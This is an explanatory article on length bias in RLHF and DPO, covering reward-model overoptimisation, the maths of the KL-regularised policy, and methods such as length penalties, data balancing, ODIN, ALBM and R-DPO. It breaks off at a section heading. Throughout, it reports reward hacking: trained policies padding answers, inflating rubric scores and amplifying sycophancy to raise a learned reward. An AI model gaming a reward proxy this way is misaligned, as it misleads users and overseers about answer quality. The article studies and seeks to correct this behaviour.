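# Length, formatting and flattery in RLHF: whether exploits move when length is controlled

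## How RLHF turns a learned score into a target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two, and RLHF turns many such choices into a score that a training algorithm can raise. ChatGPT made the method famous, and it is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format, RLHF and related methods shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning trains the model on tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the result.

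RLHF is known to make models tend to write longer answers. Developers have tried to stop this by penalising length or adjusting for it. Attention has since turned to bulleted lists, bold text, confident wording and flattery. To understand whether these habits grew because length was no longer rewarded, one has to know what the training maximises.

### From pairs of answers to a score

RLHF uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a rater preferred. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 64,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels are noisy. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

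The next step needs an assumption about where the choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a hidden number r, its reward, and sets

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A wins 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher.

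The reward model is a network that estimates these numbers. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of a next word. Training adjusts the network so that its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the final policy. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

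### From a score to a policy

The *policy* is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Call the starting version π₀ and the new version π. Training looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust.

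This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting model's answers and reweight them, exponentially, by their scores. The ideal policy invents nothing. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however high its score. But among the answers that it *might* give, small differences in score can turn into big differences in frequency, because the odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 turns even odds into roughly 148 to 1.

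The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

Practical methods only approximate this optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm, samples answers and raises the probability of those whose reward exceeds a second network's estimate of the expected reward. It also limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

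Best-of-N samples N answers from the starting model, without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.2 for N = 8 and only about 10 for N = 60,000. Researchers like it as an easy way to see what a reward model favours under mild optimisation pressure.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a different shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

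r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Z(x) term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. The first term on the right is DPO's *implicit reward*. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect or repair, but a bias toward long answers in the preference pairs can end up in the implicit reward just as it would in an explicit one.

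### When the score and the quality part ways

The reward model only approximates what people want, and the approximation gets worse as a policy is optimised against it. This is usually called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score. That "gold" score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient).

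Their result on the KL penalty is a bit deflating. Charging for distance acted much like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was no better than without the penalty. (Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.)

DPO does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

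More preference data helps, though slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to that logarithm. Once the KL budget exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the bound in their model, though the learned score may well keep rising.

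The false part of the gain often comes from a *proxy feature*, a measurable property of an answer, such as its length or number of bullet points, that raises the reward but is not itself the quality wanted. An *exploit* is a change in the policy that raises the reward through such a feature without improving the answer. The broader term is reward hacking, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define as optimisation that shifts probability toward high-scoring outputs while the true objective gets worse. They place verbosity, politeness and formatting among its shallowest forms, and explain these by noting that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning.

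Some proxy features tell us more about quality than others. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature *spurious* if the expected true quality of the answer does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features under study are fixed. Exclamation marks are probably spurious, but length mostly isn't, because a complete answer to a complicated question takes more words than an incomplete one. Length is only *partly informative*, though, since some of the extra words in a long answer may be padding or hedging. Stiennon and colleagues encountered this problem with summaries, where the right length depends on how one trades brevity against coverage.

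Whether length is spurious also depends on which other features a researcher holds constant. If the researcher measures coverage separately and holds it fixed, length may look much less informative.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

A small preference for length is enough to start the process. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was also the longer one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three preference datasets. Suppose that, in the dataset with the lowest rate, answers differed only in length. Every prompt would have one long answer and one short answer, equally good, and raters would pick the long one 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long answer's reward would then be higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, which is the positive weight on length.

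If a policy starts out giving the long answer half the time and is trained with β = 1, the optimum gives the long answer 55.7% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. Lowering β amplifies this mild preference until the policy almost always gives the long answer. The share rises to 71% at β = 0.25, 91% at β = 0.1, and 99.7% at β = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used in their standard training runs.

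The KL penalty barely limits this shift. Raising the share of long answers from half to 99.7% produces a KL divergence of about 0.67 nats, roughly the same as best-of-4 sampling. Best-of-N is even less sensitive to the size of the preference, because it uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-4 returns a short answer only if all four samples are short, so it returns a long one 94% of the time, and it would do the same if raters had favoured length by 50.1% to 49.9%.

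These are not forecasts. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, and real answers differ in a hundred ways besides length. But the mechanism is general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked it out for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), and their result covers any bounded feature of an answer. Under weak pressure, the average level of the feature changes by approximately

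covariance(feature, reward) / β

with the covariance taken over answers from the starting policy. (Their own β is the inverse of the one here.) In the toy example the covariance is 0.25 × 0.23, so at β = 1 the formula predicts a rise of 5.7 percentage points, which matches.

The formula depends on the feature's covariance with the reward, so a feature can become more common even if the reward model doesn't respond to it directly. If a reward model responded only to thoroughness, and thorough answers tended to be long, the policy's answers would still get longer. The feature also has to vary among the starting policy's answers. In the toy example at β = 0.1, a policy that starts with 1% long answers ends with about 9%, while the one that started with 50% ended with 91%. A reward model can therefore reward a feature strongly while the policy uses it little, or the reverse.

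Under strong optimization pressure, the averages no longer reliably predict the direction of the change, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with extreme rewards can reverse that direction.

### What the pairs leave open

Raters picked the longer answer somewhat more often, which could mean they wanted length or something that came with it. Suppose one group of raters likes long answers as such, while another likes answers that deal with every part of the question and doesn't care about length. If the answers that cover more are always the longer ones in this dataset, both groups will make the same choices and produce the same reward model. Collecting another million pairs from the same source would not separate the two groups, because the answers that cover more would still be the longer ones. Lamparth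 and colleagues make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, and that the ambiguity does not shrink with sample size.

The difference shows up later, when the policy starts to produce kinds of answers that the dataset lacked, such as long ones that cover very little. The first group would be content with these answers, and the second would be annoyed. The reward model's training data doesn't show which group it came from.

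*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder, a third factor associated with both the answers and the raters' judgements of them. The paper also notes that a reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out test pairs and still have learned the wrong thing, because the test pairs contain the same shortcut as the training pairs.

There is evidence for that from robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), policies trained on reward models that predicted held-out preferences well often failed at the task, and the failing policies scored higher on the learned reward than policies trained on the true reward. In one case the learned reward kept rising as a robot moved into, past and behind a person's head. More data fixed the problem in some tasks but not in others.

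Separating the effect of padding from the effect of coverage requires adding something to ordinary preference data. A researcher could write the same content at two lengths and ask raters to choose, or could assume that certain differences between answers don't matter. Most methods for removing length bias instead measure how reward varies with length and subtract that, which removes the reward for padding and quite possibly some of the reward for coverage.

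Setting the weight on length to zero returns the policy in the toy example to even odds, because the example contains nothing else to exploit. A real reward model still responds to tone, layout, certainty and agreement, as well as to whatever it has learned about actual quality, and exp(reward/β) still reweights the policy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the optimization pressure can move onto another proxy feature, a shift they call *reward bias substitution*. The policy could also learn to give better answers, or its answers could simply get shorter and worse.

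## Why longer answers score higher

A policy can only move from length to another exploit if it was already exploiting length. There is good evidence that policies exploited length, though some of the extra words were useful.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the policy trained on human feedback and a model trained only to imitate human summaries. With length adjusted for, labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than without the adjustment.

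So most of the improvement survived. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human labels with training on AI labels, reports a similar result. The two policies' summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters, against 132 for the supervised model, and both policies still beat that model by a similar margin after a regression-based correction for length. The paper cautions that this correction assumes the regression has captured how length affects preference. But a chatbot has much more room to pad its answers than a summariser working under a tight length limit.

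### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues studied longer answers by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains about 20,000 human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred; they used 100,000 pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote the two replies in each pair under different prompts, for instance with an added request to be unhelpful, and the prompts, rather than a person, determined which reply counted as preferred.

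| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't just reflect some questions needing longer answers than others.

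For the third row, the researchers sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training, and averaged the differences across buckets. If PPO had made answers better at every length, most of the reward gain would have shown up within the buckets. On WebGPT, almost none of it did. The reward went up because the policy's answers had moved into the buckets for longer answers, which scored higher before training too.

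The 2% figure is uncertain because WebGPT answers grew so much that few length buckets held many answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be inflated, because its starting answers were already near the length limit and the policy had less to gain by writing more. Still, length accounted for most of the gain on two of the three datasets under either setting.

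Then they threw away the learned reward and trained on length alone. The replacement reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

which peaks when the answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward contains no information about what people like, and yet the resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the full reward model did.

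The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may well favor longer answers themselves. That preference alone doesn't explain why, on WebGPT and RLCD, training a policy on length worked better than picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The two methods were close on Stack. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policies wrote longer answers but did worse on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target by being more descriptive.

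This makes the result weaker evidence against long answers than it first appears, and stronger evidence of a problem with the reward models. By this test, thousands of preference judgements had produced a training signal hardly better than a word count.

### From a slight skew to a strong preference

As the previous section noted, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one in these datasets, between 56% and 63% of the time. Raters' habits explain some of this. People comparing two summaries may prefer the one that tells them more, which is usually the longer one.

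The instructions given to labellers probably matter too. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers treated each summary's length as its budget and chose the summary that used its budget better. Length had no significant effect on their judgements. It is hard to tell how much the instruction contributed without a second group of labellers who judged the same summaries but weren't given it.

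Raters can't be the only cause, however, because RLCD uses no raters and has the largest skew of the three. A reply written to be helpful tends to be longer than one written to be unhelpful, and a reward model can learn from that difference just as easily.

The reward model then exaggerates the lean. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, and asked whether other people and the reward model would prefer the edited versions. People did 84.1% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did 82.8% of the time, which is nearly the same. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. Shortening cost an edit about 8 points with people and 20 with the reward model. (Some of both drops could be because edits that shorten a summary improve it less.)

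*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dialogues, where *Loose lips sink ships* had already reported a strong correlation between reward and length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Gemma2-9B had an overall accuracy of 66%, but it picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when that answer was longer and only 48% of the time, slightly below chance, when it was shorter.

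Reward models rely heavily on length, even though choosing the longer answer is right only 58% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's confidence in each training pair and found that it barely separated the two answers in most pairs. Where it was confident, it usually preferred the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were pairs where it did so but the label favoured the shorter one. They suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the better answer is plainly longer, has an outsized influence on training. That would help explain why balancing the lengths in RLCD, one of several fixes they tried, only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

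Optimisation then amplifies the bias towards longer answers again, through the exponential reweighting described in the previous section. Answers can end up twice as long even if nobody wanted that.

### DPO answers grow too

DPO can make answers longer even though it has no separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The preferred answers in their data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. But the policies trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

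On HH, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at about the same point, and further training only increased length and KL divergence. Park and colleagues think the policy quickly learned to write longer answers and then failed to learn subtler aspects of quality.

DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy generated. An audit that used only the training pairs would have missed this relationship.

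Some of that contrast is just arithmetic. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

β × Σ log(π(token)/π₀(token))

with each probability conditional on the text so far. When the answers come from π itself, the terms of this sum are positive on average, because their average is a KL divergence. Longer answers have more terms, so they tend to get higher scores. Some correlation would appear on the policy's own answers even if the preference pairs had no length skew at all. The arithmetic can't explain why the answers doubled in length, though, and that is the part users notice.

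One possible explanation is the training objective. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation process is itself sensitive to length, regardless of what raters prefer. If this is the cause, even perfectly balanced preference data might not stop answers from getting longer.

### The part of length that is quality

People probably do find longer answers useful sometimes. Zhao and colleagues, who designed a method to remove length from the reward, acknowledge in their limitations section that human preferences may depend on length, since thorough explanations tend to be longer and some users explicitly ask for detail.

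Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, treat the quality that a judge perceives as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question). On this view, length affects preference mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

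They tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares answers with a fixed set of reference answers. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the references, and also acted as judge. In one test they pasted each answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers stuffed with broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones, and they also lost. GPT-4 evidently did not judge answers by length alone.

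In another test, they asked for concise or detailed answers without restricting anything else. GPT-4 preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 66% of the time and the concise answers only 16% of the time. The figures for human raters were 62% and 11%, so the preference for detail is not unique to AI judges. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tried also scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest.

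The decomposition is useful, but it doesn't settle how much length is worth. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, whether or not the reader wanted it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while human raters preferred a much shorter one. Text pasted three times is also easy to catch, and a policy under training can learn padding that is harder to spot, such as a paragraph of relevant but unneeded background.

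If length stands in for completeness, adding length should stop raising the score once the answer is complete. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they trained a small network to fit the reward model's score using only the answer's length. The fitted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly. Neither a single correlation coefficient nor a fixed penalty per token captures this change in slope.

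The figure of 100 tokens may not carry over to other settings. The curve comes from HH, where answers average under 80 tokens, so the reward model was trained on fewer examples beyond the bend. On WebGPT, where the dataset's answers average 169 tokens, Singhal and colleagues' policy reached 230 tokens and still received more reward than the starting model.

Matching answers by length gives another estimate of how much of the improvement is real. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, an open family of chat models, before and after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter version's answers grew from 184 to 267 words, and its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual references. Against references similar in length to its own answers, it rose by 7.0 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the measured gain therefore remained,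 far more than the 2% on WebGPT, although the WebGPT figure is based on a reward model's scores and these are based on a judge's verdicts.

### Length under rubric rewards

Most of these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and some newer reward models penalise length. But Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still give the correlation between reward and length as a recurring example of what goes wrong in both RLHF and DPO. The same correlation has also appeared in a newer kind of training meant to be more precise about quality.

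Rubric-based training replaces the single learned score with a checklist written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions. Their verifier agreed with a panel of frontier models on about 92% of criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

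Longer answers may score higher because the checklists mostly reward including things. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as listing at least three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer might ramble or mislead. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When answers to the same prompt got longer, they tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but no more of the others.

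A panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings rose by 1.1 for completeness but fell by 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. The longer answers contained more false claims largely because they contained more claims. Answers that met more presence criteria had more errors, but not a higher error rate. The judges' instructions may have influenced their preferences, because they told the judges to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they describe the link between presence criteria and length as a correlation.

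A follow-up, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), gives reason to doubt that length itself did the damage. It reports that rubric training sharply lowered a separate rating of how appropriate the answers were, and that a variant with answers 42% shorter did no better. Changing the weights of the criteria left the rating at 25.3, against 54.1 for the untrained model. A KL penalty protected the rating only by keeping the policy from learning much. But training the model to imitate the answers that came with the same rubrics raised the rating to 66.3. The problem came from turning those rubrics into a reward that adds up points for each item, which the policy earned by writing more.

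## Ways of removing the reward for length in training

Researchers have tried to remove the reward for length from the preference pairs, the reward model, the DPO loss, and the score just before it reaches the policy. Nearly all of these methods shorten answers. It is harder to tell whether the answers improve, because some of the reward for length was deserved and nobody knows exactly how much.

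### A charge for every token

The simplest control subtracts a fixed amount for each token of the answer:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − α × L(y)

Here L(y) is the answer's length in tokens and α sets the size of the length penalty. Singhal and colleagues based that size on the standard deviation of the rewards. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a constant that the developer tunes, because the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy's answers change.

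In the formula for the ideal policy, the length penalty multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−α/β) for each extra token, whatever the prompt. If α/β is 0.01, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival must make up a factor of about 2.7 in some other way. The penalty treats a necessary step in a derivation the same as padding of equal length. It is also linear, so a penalty large enough to cancel the early rise in Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve keeps penalising tokens at the same rate beyond the bend at about 100 tokens.

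Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no value network, and plotted GPT-4's score for each policy against its average answer length. They compared methods by their best scores at each length, so that longer answers alone couldn't make a method look better. By this measure, the length penalty helped, as did some other methods, but those needed careful tuning. A heavier KL penalty held length down but also lowered the score. Clipping extreme rewards worked at some thresholds, but clipping too aggressively kept the policy from learning much. Limiting each PPO update more tightly raised the score by about 2.5 points.

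Penalizing length can also change other features of the answers. In a GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (described in a later section), the policy became more confident and less accurate.

### Balancing the preference pairs

Developers can also remove the length skew from the data by discarding preference pairs until the longer answer wins about as often as it loses, so that length no longer helps predict the label. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but barely changed on RLCD.

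The reward models also became much worse at predicting people's choices. In a survey of 30 published methods for removing reward biases, Lamparth and colleagues report that accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points on Stack and 6.9 points on RLCD. Ignoring length should lower accuracy a little, but the balanced WebGPT model did worse than always picking the longer answer, which is right at least 55.7% of the time in these datasets.

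A simulated judge preferred the balanced policy to the standard one 57% of the time on Stack and 44% of the time on RLCD. Removing too much of the reward for length can't explain why the policy got worse on RLCD, because almost all of that reward remained. Perhaps the discarded pairs contained other useful information.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing on WebGPT and lost less accuracy, from 62.2% to 59.1%. But their policy's answers shrank to 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answer 45% of the time and the balanced policy's 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. This looks like *overcorrection*, in which a control removes useful content along with the padding and quality falls. (GPT-4o may also just have liked the longer answers,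 which were twice the length.)

### A small model that absorbs length

The method in *Loose lips sink ships* keeps all the pairs and trains two reward models on them together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one with 560 million. It multiplies their outputs:

r̂(x,y) ∝ r_main(x,y) × r_small(x,y)

Training adjusts both models so that their combined score predicts the raters' choices. When the small model predicts the choice in a pair confidently and correctly, the loss on that pair is small, so the main model learns little from it. After training, PPO uses only the main model.

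For this to work, the small model has to learn length and little else. It has a higher learning rate and less capacity, a combination that earlier studies had linked to learning simple, coarse patterns. Training also adds random noise to its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The noise obscures an answer's content but not its length.

However, the loss has no term for length. The small model could learn any crude pattern, including crude signs of quality, and the main model could still learn any part of the length preference that is too subtle for the small one.

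Lamparth and colleagues report that human raters preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The answers were also shorter in all six configurations. They give no error bars, and the test prompts came from the same HH data as the training pairs.

### Two reward heads, one of them discarded

The method that Chen and colleagues call ODIN separates length from quality inside a single reward model, and its loss does mention length. The last layer gets two outputs, or *disentangled reward heads*: q for quality and ℓ for length. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices:

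ranking loss = −log σ(q(A) + ℓ(A) − q(B) − ℓ(B))

where A is the preferred answer and σ converts a reward gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Another term pushes length into one head and out of the other:

length loss = |corr(q, L)| − corr(ℓ, L)

The correlation term reaches its minimum of −1 when q has no correlation with length and ℓ tracks length perfectly. The last term, |w_q · w_ℓ|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards right angles, so that the heads use different parts of the network's internal representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the extra terms without learning anything, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. Reinforcement learning then uses only q as the reward.

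ODIN tested its method on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. The reward's correlation with length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. For answers of 210 tokens or more, ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary ones had length penalties, reward clipping and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies, most clearly at 260 tokens.

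Despite the near-zero correlation, q still picked the longer answer more often than the raters did. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model agreed with them on 86.8% of those pairs and on 39.3% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. For q the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. So the ordinary model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time, and q about 73%.

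The length loss allows this because it computes the correlation over a batch of answers to many prompts, whereas each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

### ODIN on other data, and a length head that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues trained an ODIN reward model on WebGPT and got much weaker results. They also tested their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). The error rates below are split by whether raters preferred the longer answer.

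| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when longer answer preferred | Errors on other pairs | Tokens per answer after PPO | Win / tie / loss against ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 |
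| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

The ODIN policy did no better than the ordinary policy overall. It lost 40% to 26% on the length-sensitive data, where a longer answer was wanted, and won 30% to 22% on the rest.

The error rates may explain the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. Raters preferred the longer answer in about 60% of the WebGPT pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 74% of the time, and the ODIN model slightly less than half the time. So this version of ODIN removed the whole preference for longer answers, including the part the raters shared. The original ODIN model removed only a small part of that preference and stayed as accurate.

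The two teams also ran different tests. Chen and colleagues compared policies at matched lengths, while Bu and colleagues compared them at the same training step, when the ODIN answers were about a fifth shorter. A judge that favors detail would give the ODIN answers lower scores for being shorter.

Lamparth and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2026) got an even worse result with a 3-billion-parameter model. The ODIN policy's length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often it would win if both answers were the same length, was 12.2%, against 19.0% for the ordinary policy. But the model had scored 17.0% before reinforcement learning, so the ODIN run may simply have failed.

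Bu and colleagues blame ODIN's losses on its treating every prompt alike. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. ALBM therefore keeps both heads and adds a third, p, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x) × ℓ(x,y)

Training keeps ODIN's length and orthogonality terms, and also requires q and ℓ to each predict the raters' choices on their own. The reward model picks the longer answer about 60% of the time, close to the raters' own rate. It also has the smallest correlation with length in the table, which again shows that this correlation is a poor measure of how a model chooses between two answers to the same prompt.

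Bu and colleagues tested whether p works as intended by taking pairs of answers from four Reddit forums, lengthening one answer and shortening the other, and measuring how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The size of the change tracked each forum's human preference for length more closely with ALBM than with ODIN.

ALBM's weakness is that p is learned from the same preference data as everything else. It reflects how much raters favoured length on a kind of prompt, but can't separate their need for detail from their tolerance of padding. Where p is high, ALBM may still reward padding. The policy comparison also comes from a single run.

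### Length terms in DPO

In DPO, length controls go into the loss. Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which takes the usual gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B and adds a length term:

r̂(A) − r̂(B) + α × (L(A) − L(B))

When raters prefer the longer response, R-DPO's length term already accounts for part of their choice, so the policy needs to move less towards that response than it would if they had preferred the shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the ideal result is the policy one would get by subtracting α per token from DPO's implicit reward. R-DPO therefore amounts to a fixed penalty per token, which doesn't adjust for how long a response the prompt needs.

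The penalty shortened answers. On the Reddit summaries with β = 0.05, however, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% at both strengths of the penalty. Park and colleagues described this drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. At other values of β, and on HH, the changes in win rate were within the noise.

Length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 penalised settings. Some of that comes from summing the reward over tokens, as the previous section described. When another team tried R-DPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the answers got shorter and the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell.

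SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the reward itself to

(β / L(y)) × log π(y|x)

SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so an answer no longer gets more reward just because the sum has more terms. SimPO also drops the starting model π₀ from the formula, so nothing in its reward keeps the policy near where it began. This makes its results hard to interpret as evidence about length, because the published comparisons change several parts of the method at once. Lamparth and colleagues could not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

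### Subtracting a fitted curve

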